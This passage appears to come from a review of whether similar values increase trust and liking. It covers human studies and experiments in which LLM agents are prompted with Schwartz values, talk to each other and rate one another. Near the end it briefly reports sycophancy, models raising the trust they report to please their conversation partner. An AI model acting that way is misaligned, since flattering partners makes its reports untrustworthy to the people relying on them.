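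After one week, actual similarity in values had a slightly negative correlation with liking. The correlation rose over the following weeks to a peak of about 0.17, which accounts for only 3% of the variation in liking. Perceived similarity in values accounted for at most 7%, a correlation of about 0.26, and actual similarity in personality never accounted for more than 1%. The peak of 0.17 for actual value similarity falls between the 2008 meta-analysis's averages for short interactions and existing relationships, but it may slightly overstate the effect because it is the highest of five measurements.

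To work out what caused what, Curry and Kenny compared correlations across time. If similar values lead to liking, early similarity should predict later liking better than early liking predicts later similarity. They found this pattern for values. It suggested that actual similarity led to perceived similarity and that both led to liking, with perceived similarity mattering more at first and actual similarity becoming more important later. The method is suggestive at best, since an unmeasured factor could produce the same pattern. Curry and Kenny also did no significance tests, because the 336 ratings came from only 48 people.

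The students always overestimated how similar their housemates were to them, and they did so more as the eight weeks went on. Actual similarity could still become more important over the same period, because a student who overestimated their similarity to everyone in the house could still know which housemates were most like them.

Curry and Kenny suggest two reasons why values would matter more than personality. Values are easier to see, because they affect whether someone spends the evening on sport, politics or studying. They also give people something to do together. Two students who both care about athletics can play basketball, and may come to like each other because of the time they spend playing. The first reason is encouraging for the Osaka design, since it implies that a conversation about hobbies could reveal something about values. The second does not apply there, because the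 agents only talk to each other.

### When values start to matter

Psychologists have proposed that relationships develop in stages, and some designers of agent simulations have borrowed these theories. Bernard Murstein's stimulus-value-role theory, from the early 1970s, describes how people choose a spouse. In the stimulus stage, people respond to what they can see, usually physical appearance. In the value stage, LibreTexts' *Theories of Mate Selection* describes the couple comparing values after spending some time together, and a textbook from Macmillan gives beliefs about religion and sex as examples of what they now share. In the role stage, the couple consider whether they would work well together in roles such as husband and wife or parents. The theory predicts that shared values have little effect on a first meeting and matter most once the two have started to talk seriously.

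According to Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor's social penetration theory, published in 1973, people first talk about safe matters, such as where they grew up and what music they like. If the conversations are rewarding, they cover more topics and reveal more about each one, and only later get to their fears and deepest values. The theory predicts when people will be able to find out that they are similar, but not that similar people will like each other.

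The slow rise in Curry and Kenny's correlations fits both theories. In Byrne's experiments, though, participants responded to a stranger's attitudes as soon as they had read them, so the delay isn't necessary. Time probably matters mainly because people usually take a while to reveal what they value. Someone who states their religion in a dating profile reveals it at the start, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed sequence of stages.

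Both theories predict that values will have little effect in a ten-turn conversation about hobbies, and more effect if the conversation continues or moves on to more personal subjects. But an agent whose only instruction is to prize tradition might bring up tradition in its first reply, leaving no delay to observe. A simulation also cannot test a stage theory if its designer has written the stages into the rules, for example by letting agents compare values only from their third meeting onwards.

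### How friends come to be alike

Friends resemble each other for at least three reasons, and only one of them involves attraction to similar people. People may choose similar friends (selection), grow more alike after becoming friends (influence), or have more opportunity to meet similar people. *Adolescent Social Networks and Physical, Verbal, and Indirect Aggression in China* gives the example of a drinker, who is more likely to meet other drinkers in a pub.

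*Effects of Friendship Influence and Normative Pressure on Adolescent Attitudes and Behaviors* maps friendships among 2,838 adolescents in 29 German school grades, where students tended to have about as much academic drive as the peers around them. A single snapshot of a social network cannot show whether hard-working students sought each other out or friends encouraged each other to work.

To distinguish selection from influence, researchers record students' friendships and attitudes several times and fit a model that estimates changes in both together. The model estimates whether students who are already similar are more likely to become or stay friends (selection), and whether students move towards the attitudes of their current friends (influence). As *Social Comparison Effects on Academic Self-Concepts* points out, a researcher who ignores selection can mistake it for influence. Following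 students who already share a classroom also removes much of the difference in their opportunities to meet, although they still sit next to some classmates and take the bus with others.

*Peers and Homophobic Attitudes in Adolescence* applied this approach to homophobic attitudes, which are fairly close to values. Friends' attitudes grew more alike over time, but similar attitudes did not consistently make students more likely to become friends. Very different attitudes made dislike more likely, but only between a boy and a girl. This is some evidence from outside the laboratory that disagreement repels people more than agreement attracts them.

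Selection does appear for some traits. In *Social contagion of academic behavior*, adolescents were more likely to start friendships with peers who were about as engaged in school as they were, with an odds ratio of 1.30, where 1 would mean no effect. The odds ratio for influence was 26.05, but it describes changes in engagement rather than in friendships, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly. Similar engagement had no significant effect on whom the students admired, even though admired peers also influenced them. By contrast, *Socio-Cognitive Processes and Peer-Network Influences in Defending and Bystanding* found that adolescents tended to befriend classmates who differed from them in moral distress.

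The Osaka design avoids two of these problems because the researchers assign each agent's value before the conversation and decide who talks to whom. It also leaves out selection, which in these studies means the choice of partner.

Among friends, greater similarity seems to go with slightly more closeness. *Friends tend to be somewhat closer if their demographic characteristics are similar* (Hedrih, 2026) reports Markus Jokela's analysis of 7,699 people, with an average age of 26, in the German family panel PAIRFAM. Participants named people they shared personal thoughts with, spent time with, exchanged practical help with or sometimes quarrelled with, and said how close they felt to each. They felt somewhat closer to friends of exactly their own age, and women felt closer to female friends than to male ones. Having the same parenthood status went with more closeness among men but less among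 women. Similarity in marital status was very weakly linked to closeness.

This is a large study, but it is about demographic similarity, and two people of the same age can have entirely different values. Opportunity can explain why friends are the same age, though influence cannot. Many friends of the same age probably met at school, and may be close because they have known each other for years. The study also covers only people with whom the participants already had a relationship, so it provides little evidence about attraction between strangers.

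Similarity in personality seems to matter even less among friends. *Friends’ Personality Similarity and Its Association with Friendship Well-Being* (2026) examined 371 groups of four friends. The friends were similar in most of the five broad personality traits and overestimated how similar they were. But similarity had no effect on how satisfied they were with the friendship. Satisfaction depended more on each person's own personality, and especially on how they saw their friend's personality.

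### People whom everyone trusts

That result raises the possibility that some people are good company for almost anyone. The same could be true of trust, perhaps even more so. A liar might enjoy another liar's company but would still rather lend money to someone honest. The management scholars behind the 1995 definition of trust also proposed that people trust those who seem able, benevolent and honest, and none of these qualities requires the two people to be alike. Even Cvetkovich and Winter say that honesty about one's motives is often a salient value, and that people who appear to hide their motives seem to have different values.

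*Predicting interpersonal attraction from small samples* reanalysed the data from Newcomb's house and found that a man's first impressions of his housemates did not predict very well whom he would like at the end. The housemates' general popularity after one week predicted this just as well. The proposed explanation is that one person's first week with someone is a small sample of what that person is like, and the group's combined opinion is a larger one. The men must have agreed to some extent about who was likeable, but this is only indirect evidence about shared values, because they may have been responding to humour or good looks instead.

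Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that people in most countries rank benevolence at or near the top of their values and power at or near the bottom. A benevolent person is therefore similar in values to most of the people they meet. If nearly everyone trusts them, this could be because benevolence is a good sign in a partner or because most people value it themselves. Separating these explanations requires raters who put power first, who are uncommon among people but whom a researcher can create as agents in whatever number is needed.

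The following invented trust ratings, on a five-point scale, show how both effects could be present at once.

| | Partner who values power | Partner who values universalism |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who values power | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Rater who values universalism | 2.8 | 4.4 |

Both raters trust the universalist more. Averaged over the two raters, the universalist scores 4.1 and the partner who values power scores 3.1, so universalism adds one point. Matching pairs average 3.9 and mismatched pairs 3.3, so similarity adds another 0.6. A researcher who recruited only universalist raters would see a gap of 1.6 points between matched and mismatched partners, and could easily attribute all of it to similarity.

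## Giving an AI agent values and checking that it shows them

A researcher can use a single sentence to tell a rater to value power most, but the model may not act on it. If it doesn't, "matched" and "clashing" pairs don't actually differ in similarity, so equal ratings can't show whether similarity matters. Experimenters therefore run a manipulation check, which tests whether a treatment changed what they meant it to change. The Osaka group used a questionnaire for this check before its agents talked, and its best prompt worked well. In a larger study, where researchers judged agents' values from what they wrote in discussions, more than half of the agents failed by the stricter of two standards.

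### The Osaka questionnaire test

Sakamoto and colleagues compared eight ways of telling a model what to value. In half of the prompts they addressed the model directly, as in the power prompt quoted earlier, and in the other half they said that the following answers came from a person with that value. Some prompts included a definition of the value. They put the instruction either in the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation, or at the start of the user's message. They tested all eight designs in English and Japanese on three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

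Each model then filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which Schwartz and colleagues developed for people. It has 40 short descriptions of a person, such as someone who wants to be rich, and respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a scale from 1 to 6. The models saw the descriptions one at a time in random order, and the group repeated the questionnaire 50 times. The repetitions show how consistent a model's answers are, but they are not equivalent to 50 respondents.

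The group scored the answers with a measure adapted from *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023):

C = mean score on items for the target value − mean score on all other items

The scores in this formula run from 0 to 1, so an answer of 1 becomes 0, an answer of 6 becomes 1, and each step is worth 0.2. Three of the 40 portraits are about power. Suppose an agent is told to value power and answers 6, 6 and 5 on these. Its scores are 1, 1 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.93. If its answers to the other 37 portraits average 2, their mean score is 0.2, and C is 0.93 − 0.2 = 0.73. An agent that answers 6 to every portrait gets a C of 0, because it rates power no higher than the other values.

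The group averaged C over the ten basic values for each prompt design. The table shows each model's best average and how many of the eight designs produced enough valid answers to score.

| Model | Best C, English | Best C, Japanese | Designs scored, English | Designs scored, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.82 | 0.70 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.68 | 0.52 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.51 | 8 | 3 |

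In both English and Japanese, Gemini scored best with a system prompt that addressed the model directly and defined the value. Without the definition, its score fell to 0.73 in English and 0.62 in Japanese. The definition may have helped partly by giving the model words to match to the portraits. For example, the definition of power mentions wealth and authority, and the power portraits describe people who want money or want to be in charge.

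Gemini scored higher still, at 0.88 in English and 0.78 in Japanese, when the prompt named all the basic values in one of Schwartz's four higher-order groups. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that models find broad concepts easier to follow. The formula could also explain some of the difference. Also identifying with the achievement portraits lowers an agent's score when the target is power but raises it when the target is self-enhancement.

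### What a high score means

A C of 0.82 is a gap of 4.1 points on the six-point scale. No answer can be higher than 6, so the agents' answers to portraits outside their assigned value averaged at most 1.9. They rejected nearly everything else, and the questionnaire includes portraits about staying safe and helping the people close to you. A real person who puts power first might answer 5 on the power portraits and average 4 on the rest, which gives a C of 0.2. Exaggerated answers therefore score higher, which helps create a strong contrast between agents but makes them less like people.

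The formula also doesn't account for how the model answers without a prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this for GPT-4o in *Human Values Matter*, using a 57-item version of the questionnaire. Unprompted, the model averaged 5.5 on benevolence and 3.2 on power, which correspond to C values of about 0.19 and −0.32 if the other nine values count equally. Prompts that assigned either value raised its score to between 5.9 and 6.0, so the benevolence prompt changed the score much less. An experiment with one agent for each value therefore mixes agents that are close to the model's usual character with agents that are far from it. If other agents prefer the benevolent one, they may just be responding to the model's usual manner.

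### Refusals in Japanese

Sakamoto and colleagues stopped testing a design if a model failed to give a valid answer to four or more of the 40 portraits (10%) in the first round. They treat these failures as refusals. For the basic values, 8 of the 24 combinations of model and design went unscored in English and 14 in Japanese.

They suggest that the models had learned from Japanese text to avoid direct assertions and conflict. But that should have made Gemini refuse more often too, and it produced scores for the same six designs in both languages, while GPT-4o dropped from eight designs to three in Japanese. The refusals probably have more to do with how each company trained its model to handle such requests in Japanese.

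Refusals didn't affect Gemini's winning design, which the group later used in the dialogues. The lower Japanese score matters more. If agents express their assigned values less strongly in Japanese, matched and clashing pairs differ less, and similarity should have a smaller effect on their ratings. A researcher could easily mistake this for a cultural difference between Japanese and English speakers.

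### Agents that discuss public issues

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether agents show their values in conversation. They based 1,238 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and social attitudes. Each persona had a position on two dimensions. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and family authority, to secular-rational values, such as science and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and participation. The persona prompt contained these positions and a short biography that included details such as age, country, job and religion. It also assigned the agent a random communication style: persuasive, receptive to other views, both or neither.

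The agents discussed claims on 15 topics, such as water limits for farmers and changes to the retirement age. They had nearly 3,900 conversations of about ten turns each, with replies limited to 30 words. Each agent had about six conversations and carried a summary of the earlier ones into each new one.

A separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, then rated each agent's writing on a five-point scale for each dimension. Atif and colleagues call an agent faithful if it expressed its assigned position in its first two conversations. For an agent with a traditional persona, a rating of "leaning traditional" or "strongly traditional" counted as faithful under both of their standards. A rating of "balanced" counted only under the lenient one, and a secular rating counted under neither.

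| Model | Faithful, strict | Faithful, lenient | Faithful without demographic details, strict | Later drift, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 71.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 39.0% | 6.4% |

With every model, more than half of the agents failed the strict standard. The scoring may explain some of these failures, because the standards are written for agents assigned to one side of a dimension and many personas had a balanced position. If a "balanced" verdict always counted as a strict failure, these agents could never pass. Agents assigned to one side were indeed much more likely to be faithful.

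The scoring rule can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judge also found fewer balanced agents than the researchers had created. About 20% of the personas were balanced on both dimensions. By the end, the judge classified 13% of the GPT-4o agents that way, and about 7% to 8% of the agents using the other two models. Many agents ended up traditional and focused on survival. The topics may have encouraged this, since it is hard to discuss unemployment benefits or crop prices without talking about economic security.

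The judge is also fairly unreliable. Atif and colleagues had two people rate 40 of the conversations and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The judge's agreement with the two people was 0.41. Its agreement was much higher with one of them (0.67) than with the other (0.35), so people also interpret the values in the same text differently. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the exact percentages uncertain.

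### What made agents less faithful

Removing the demographic details raised strict faithfulness by 27 percentage points for GPT-4o, 24 for Gemini and 7 for Gemma. These details probably lowered faithfulness by giving the models other clues about how to behave. If a prompt describes a young software engineer with traditional values, the model may write what it associates with young software engineers.

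Part of the increase may instead come from the choice of agents. The researchers ran this test on only 82 agents, chosen to cover every combination of positions evenly, so a smaller share were balanced on both dimensions than in the main study. Running the same 82 agents with and without their biographies would give a cleaner comparison.

Agents with a persuasive communication style also had higher odds of being unfaithful to their assigned values, about three times as high for Gemini and Gemma and five times for GPT-4o. Atif and colleagues suspect that an agent trying to persuade chooses arguments that sound convincing and socially acceptable, even if they don't fit those values. The Osaka agents had no biography or communication style that could conflict with their value, which should make their task easier.

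### Whether values last

Few agents drifted after the first two conversations, but the design favoured this result. The judge compared an agent's position in those two conversations with its position over its whole history, which included the same two conversations. It also gave both verdicts in a single response, which may have made them more consistent. The agents were also told that values are "deeply ingrained" and that meaningful change takes repeated engagement, so an agent that hardly changed may just have been following instructions.

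*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) found much less stability in older models. The researchers told models to play characters such as Gandalf, had each character chat about a subject such as chess or grammar, and then gave it the 40-item questionnaire. For each value, they ranked the characters by how strongly each one endorsed it, once after a chat about one subject and again after a chat about another. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings would mean that the subject made no difference to the order.

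With the most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B, the correlation was 0.42 after three messages and 0.15 after 43. By comparison, a study that followed people from age 20 to 28 found a correlation of 0.66. As the conversations grew longer, the characters' values became more alike. In a similarity experiment, this would gradually remove the differences between characters who started with clashing values.

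The Osaka agents may keep their values more consistently, because their prompt names the value, while Kovač's models had to infer Gandalf's values. But the Osaka group measured values only in its preliminary experiment, without a conversation beforehand. Repeating the questionnaire after the agents' ten turns would show whether they still held the assigned value when they rated each other.

### Why an agent can pass a questionnaire and fail in conversation

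A questionnaire covers every value directly. An agent told to value power reads a description of someone who wants to be in charge, and only has to recognise that it fits. In a conversation, nobody asks about the value, so the agent has to work it into a reply about crop prices or gardening. The agent also has to respond to its partner and sound natural, and these aims can keep it from expressing the value.

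The Osaka test and the World Values Survey simulation also differed in their models, their values and how extreme their personas were, so the difference between questionnaires and conversation doesn't fully explain the gap between their results.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* that a strong instruction can also affect free text. They gave models dilemmas in which two values conflict, such as a dam that would increase one country's power but damage the environment downstream. They told the models to act as someone "strictly governed by a single supreme principle" and named a value. A judge model then scored how strongly the responses expressed each of the ten values. When the assigned value was power, it rose from ninth place to first with GPT-5.2 and from tenth to first with Qwen3-Max. In both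 models, each of the ten values came first when it was assigned.

However, power is harder to avoid in a dilemma about a dam than in a chat about hobbies. Also, even when the researchers asked ten models to evaluate power positively, their responses averaged slightly below neutral. An agent told to value power might therefore sound half-hearted when it follows its instructions, and its partner could miss the value or mistake it for ordinary ambition.

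### One extreme value or a realistic profile

A prompt with one value is easy to write and produces a clear contrast, but few people are guided by only one value. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, cite research finding that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. They prompted seven models with one value at a time, combined the answers into simulated populations, and found that the relations between values closely matched those in human data, at around 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even one-value prompts therefore reproduced some of the structure of Schwartz's circle. Agents told to value power, for example, tended to give the neighbouring value of achievement more weight than the opposing value of universalism.

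The match improved slightly, from 0.79 to 0.83 on average, when unprompted models representing people without a dominant value made up 53% of the population. But an unprompted model is only a rough substitute for such a person. Someone who cares about both security and adventure has to choose between them, and those choices may be very different from a model's default answers.

The alternative is to give the model a person's whole profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried this with the questionnaire results of 152 Americans. They used a later version of Schwartz's theory that divides the ten values into 19. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave advice on situations where values conflict. A judge model scored the values in each response, and the researchers correlated the ranking of those values with the ranking in the person's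 profile.

| What the prompt contained | Correlation with the person's profile |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| All 19 values, each with a priority | 0.29 |
| The two most relevant values, plus any relevant ones to play down | 0.37 |

The full profile helped, but a short list chosen for the situation helped more. Demographic details had almost no effect, which is another reason to doubt that a biography conveys someone's values. Self-enhancement values such as power and achievement were the hardest to get into the responses. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's usual helpful and cautious manner.

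Human readers noticed only a small difference. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate, on a six-point scale, how strongly responses expressed particular values. The two values named in the short prompt averaged 4.62, compared with 4.44 when the prompt contained nothing about the person. However, Poole and Jahanbakhsh used a small model and much milder prompts than the Osaka group did. If people can barely see an agent's values in its advice, another agent may not react to them much either.

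Agents prompted to hold one extreme value are suitable for testing whether a model can respond to similarity at all. To estimate how much similarity matters between people, researchers need agents with several values each, so that two agents can agree about tradition and disagree about power. Similarity between these agents varies by degree and the contrasts would be weaker, so researchers would probably need many more conversations to detect an effect.

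### How values spread between agents

An agent's values can also change because of what its partner writes. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, measured this by showing an agent five other agents' answers to questions about a value before it gave its own. They had prompted some of the five to strongly endorse or reject the value. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers fitted a line:

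y = βx + c

Here x is the average score of the five answers, y is the agent's own score, and c is a constant. The slope β measures how strongly the agent follows the others. GPT-4o had an average β of 0.41, so if the others' average rises from 4 to 8, its score rises by about 1.6. Among the five models tested, the average β ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B.

Some values spread more easily than others. In tests with Qwen3-8B, self-transcendence values were the most resistant to influence of Schwartz's four groups, while preserving one's public image was among the values that shifted most. Social power also shifted little, so a model doesn't necessarily favour a value that resists influence, and may instead consistently reject it.

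The slope, β, also suggests how far a change will spread between agents. If each agent passes on a fraction β of the shift it sees, the shift remaining after three steps is β³ of the original, which is 94% for a β of 0.98 and 2% for a β of 0.28. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they arranged agents in layers and influenced only the first. The value with a β of 0.98 stayed shifted through later layers, while the one with a β of 0.28 quickly returned to normal.

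In a dialogue between a power agent and a universalism agent, this kind of influence would bring their values closer. The researcher would still label them a clashing pair, but they would clash less by the time they rated each other, so the study would underestimate the effect of similarity. Liu and colleagues' target agents had no strongly worded value, so agents with an extreme persona prompt would probably change less than they did. Agents with realistic profiles may be easier to influence, which is another reason to measure their values both before and after the conversation.

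## The dialogue experiment with matched and mismatched values

For their main experiment, Sakamoto and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model that had followed value prompts best on the questionnaire. They paired agents in every combination of values, had each pair talk, and then asked the agents to rate each other. In English, agents with the same value trusted each other far more than agents with opposing values did. In Japanese, the difference was much smaller, and agents with opposing values often rated each other slightly higher than agents whose values were only moderately different.

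### Pairs, topics and ratings

The ten basic values make 55 pairs of agents, 10 with the same value and 45 with different values. The group also created agents for the four higher-order values, which make another 10 pairs, 4 with the same value and 6 with different values. Each pair had ten separate dialogues on each of two topics in both English and Japanese, for a total of 2,600 dialogues. After each dialogue, both agents rated their partner.

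Each conversation was about either hobbies or choosing a home. In the conversations about a home, the first speaker opened by asking whether price, location, size, number of rooms or condition should come first for "the house we're going to live in together". Sakamoto and colleagues meant the two topics to represent an early and a later stage of a relationship, in line with social penetration theory. But the agents had no past in either case. A pair discussing a home had not talked about hobbies first, so the design compares two topics and doesn't follow a relationship over time.

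### How the ratings changed with similarity

The table gives the average ratings for the basic values. Trust is rated out of 5, and closeness is rated out of 7 on the IOS scale.

| | Identical (10 pairs) | Same group (8 pairs) | Medium (24 pairs) | Low (13 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, English, housing | 4.52 | 3.97 | 2.90 | 2.06 |
| Trust, English, hobbies | 3.70 | 3.15 | 2.27 | 1.70 |
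| Trust, Japanese, housing | 4.15 | 3.97 | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Trust, Japanese, hobbies | 3.87 | 3.74 | 3.23 | 3.39 |
| Closeness, English, housing | 6.34 | 5.88 | 5.19 | 4.78 |
| Closeness, English, hobbies | 5.85 | 4.09 | 3.61 | 2.31 |
| Closeness, Japanese, housing | 6.01 | 5.91 | 5.74 | 5.81 |
| Closeness, Japanese, hobbies | 5.93 | 5.82 | 5.44 | 5.59 |

The pair counts are based on the assumption that hedonism belongs to openness to change, although Schwartz also places it in self-enhancement. This is the only placement for which the row averages combine to give the overall averages that the group reports.

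Sakamoto and colleagues report that ratings tended to rise with similarity, whatever the language or topic. The English results support this, with ratings falling steadily as similarity decreases in all four rows. In three of the four Japanese rows, however, low-similarity pairs scored higher than medium-similarity ones. These differences are small, between 0.07 and 0.16 points, and may be due to chance. Still, in the Japanese results, pairs with the same or related values scored higher, but pairs with opposite values did not clearly score lower than medium-similarity pairs.

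The English ratings are extreme by human standards. Agents with opposing values rated their trust in each other at 1.70 out of 5 after a chat about hobbies, while Byrne's participants mildly liked a stranger who disagreed with them half the time. Agents with the same value chose 5.85 on the closeness scale after the same chat, and people rating their closest relationship average 5.2. Prompting an agent to attach "extremely more importance" to one value may well produce extreme opinions of other agents too.

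For each condition, the next table shows the gap in ratings between identical and low-similarity pairs, divided by the overall standard deviation of the ratings in that condition. The last column estimates how much of the variation in ratings lies between the four levels of similarity, using the published averages and standard deviations.

| | Identical minus low | Overall standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations | Variation between levels |
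|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, English, housing | 2.45 | 1.52 | 1.62 | 32% |
| Trust, English, hobbies | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.34 | 22% |
| Trust, Japanese, housing | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 7% |
| Trust, Japanese, hobbies | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 8% |
| Closeness, English, housing | 1.56 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 18% |
| Closeness, English, hobbies | 3.54 | 2.32 | 1.52 | 24% |
| Closeness, Japanese, housing | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 4% |
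| Closeness, Japanese, hobbies | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 4% |

The gaps expressed in standard deviations are not effect sizes from the paper and are not comparable with effect sizes from human studies. They cover only the two extremes of similarity, which leaves out 32 of the 55 pairs. They are also scaled by the overall standard deviation, which includes differences between similarity levels that a standard effect size would remove.

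The percentages are easier to compare, because they use all the pairs. In human studies, similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in liking when people only read about a stranger, as in Byrne's forged surveys, and about 4% after a short interaction. The English agents are closer to the first figure and the Japanese agents to the second. One possible reason is that the English agents state their values so plainly that reading the transcript is like reading a survey. The Japanese percentages slightly overstate the support for the principle, because they count any difference between levels, including the reversals.

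The paper reports no significance test for the effect of similarity. A rough check can count each pair of values as one observation, which is cautious because each pair talked ten times. The English gaps are then roughly three to four times their standard error, while the Japanese gaps all fall below the usual threshold of two. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the English results but a possible one for the Japanese results on basic values. A proper test would need the individual ratings, which the researchers offer on request.

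The paper's significance tests compare two ways of assigning values to agents. Sakamoto and colleagues averaged the basic-value ratings into a grid showing how four higher-order groups rated each other, then compared it with the ratings from agents prompted with higher-order values. For trust, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.90 in English and 0.83 and 0.79 in Japanese, so the two methods lead to much the same pattern of ratings. The patterns would also match if every agent trusted universalists most, whatever its own values.

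Among people, disagreement seems to matter more than agreement, but the English agents showed the reverse. Housing trust fell by 1.4 points from high similarity (identical and same-group pairs together) to medium, and by 0.8 from medium to low. The other three English rows show the same pattern. Part of this could be a floor effect, since a rating already near 2 on a five-point scale can't fall much further. The three levels are also not evenly spaced on Schwartz's circle.

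### Similarity or a partner's general appeal

An agent's rating can be high because the agent is generous to everyone, because everyone trusts its partner, or because of something particular to the two of them. In a simple form:

rating = average + rater effect + partner effect + similarity effect

Psychologists use nearly the same formula, called the social relations model, when all members of a group rate each other. Nestler, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*, write it as:

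y = β + p + t + r

Here y is one person's rating of another, β is the average of all ratings, p is how the rater tends to see others, and t is how others tend to see the person rated. The remainder, r, is the relationship effect. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* explains that when the rating is of liking, r is the rater's unique liking for that person. A similarity effect is the part of r that depends on how alike the two people are.

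Suppose the average trust rating is 3.2, power agents give ratings 0.4 below average, and universalism agents receive ratings 0.7 above average. Without any similarity effect, a power agent should give a universalism agent 3.2 − 0.4 + 0.7 = 3.5. If it gives 2.1, the 1.4-point difference is specific to this pair, and their clashing values may be the reason.

When each person rates each other person only once, r also contains measurement error, and Nestler and colleagues note that the data cannot separate that error from the rest of r. The Osaka design makes this easier because each pair talked ten times, and a repeatedly low rating is not noise. The design also lets an agent rate a second copy of itself, such as one power agent rating another, which is impossible in a group of friends.

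Much of the liking between people is specific to the pair. *Explaining the longitudinal interplay of personality and social relationships in the laboratory* reports that the pair-specific component (r) accounted for 49% of the variation in how much participants liked each other in laboratory sessions. Similarity could explain part of that component, but so could events in the conversation, such as a shared joke or an awkward pause.

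General appeal plays some part among the agents. Sakamoto and colleagues note that trust tended to be higher among agents with self-transcendence or conservation values, which they attribute to a concern for harmony and social norms. Agents with self-enhancement or openness values had more trouble, especially with partners unlike themselves. In the formula's terms, this could be a partner effect, a rater effect or both.

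It cannot explain most of the fall in ratings, though, because identical and low-similarity pairs contain a similar mix of values. Each of the ten values forms exactly one identical pair, so all ten count equally there. Low-similarity pairs always combine a conservation value with an openness value, or a self-transcendence value with a self-enhancement value. Half of the agents in both sets therefore come from the two well-trusted groups, and any general preference for those groups cancels out. The shares of individual values differ somewhat between the sets. Power, achievement, benevolence and universalism account for 40% of the agents in identical pairs and 31% in low-similarity pairs. But even if partners with these four values received a full point more trust than the others, that would add only 0.09 to a gap of 2.45.

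The same-group pairs are a less secure basis for comparison. Three of the eight are conservation pairs, three are openness pairs, and self-enhancement and self-transcendence have one each. A researcher who left out hedonism because it belongs to two groups would have six same-group pairs, three of them from conservation. Four of the six would come from the well-trusted groups, and their average could be high for that reason alone. Comparing low-similarity pairs with identical ones is safer.

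The comparison is cleanest for the higher-order agents. With only four values, each appears equally often at every level of similarity, so rater and partner effects cancel exactly.

| Trust, higher-order values | Identical (4 pairs) | Medium (4 pairs) | Low (2 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, housing | 4.73 | 3.16 | 2.51 |
| English, hobbies | 4.06 | 2.82 | 2.12 |
| Japanese, housing | 4.20 | 3.55 | 2.74 |
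| Japanese, hobbies | 3.74 | 3.04 | 2.26 |

Trust falls steadily in all four rows as values become less similar, by about 2 points in English and 1.5 in Japanese. Something about the combination of values causes this. Closeness also falls in every row, although in the Japanese housing talks identical pairs scored only 0.01 higher than pairs with medium similarity.

A few individual results also support this. In the English housing talks, conformity agents received 5.0 from tradition agents and 1.0 from hedonism agents, the highest and lowest scores possible. The conformity agents' general appeal cannot explain both scores. The hedonism agents may be harsh raters, which would explain some of the difference, and the conformity agents presumably wrote different things to the two partners.

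Kind agents could also have raised the average for identical pairs only so much. That average was 4.52 in the English housing talks. Even if the agents in all five self-transcendence and conservation pairs had given each other 5.0, the other five pairs would have had to average at least 4.03. So agents with the less trusted values must also have trusted partners like themselves. The averages do not show whether two agents that value power get along or treat each other as rivals, since one pair's low score would barely change an average of ten pairs.

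### What could make matching agents rate each other highly

The effect in English is large and depends on the combination of values. At least three explanations fit the ratings, and the experiment lacks the controls to distinguish them, so it does not establish that the agents come to trust each other by talking.

The model may be acting out its prompt. An agent told to value hedonism, talking to a partner who keeps mentioning rules, can infer how a pleasure-seeking character would feel about someone who cares about rules and answer accordingly. If so, the conversation only needs to reveal the partner's value, and the rating comes from the model's general knowledge of people. Researchers could test this by replacing the dialogue with one sentence about the partner's value. If the pattern of ratings stayed the same, the ten turns of dialogue would have added little. Researchers could also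 ask each agent to rate a partner it has no information about, to show how trusting each persona is to begin with.

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, included such a control. They put 18 questions from a psychological trust scale to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 without any prior conversation, then asked again after either three rounds of friendly conversation with another copy of the same model or a short friendly script written entirely by the researchers. GPT-4o reported much more faith in its partner after both the conversation and the script. Gemini 2.0 rated its partner higher on both faith and predictability, and DeepSeek-V3 barely changed its answers.

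Buyl and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a model's tendency to please whoever it is talking to. Their setup encouraged it, because the partner itself asked the questions ("Do I behave in a consistent manner?"). Sycophancy alone is a poor explanation for the Osaka results, since a sycophantic model would rate all partners highly, and the English agents gave many of theirs close to the lowest score. But the scripts show that merely having certain text in its input can change the trust a model reports.

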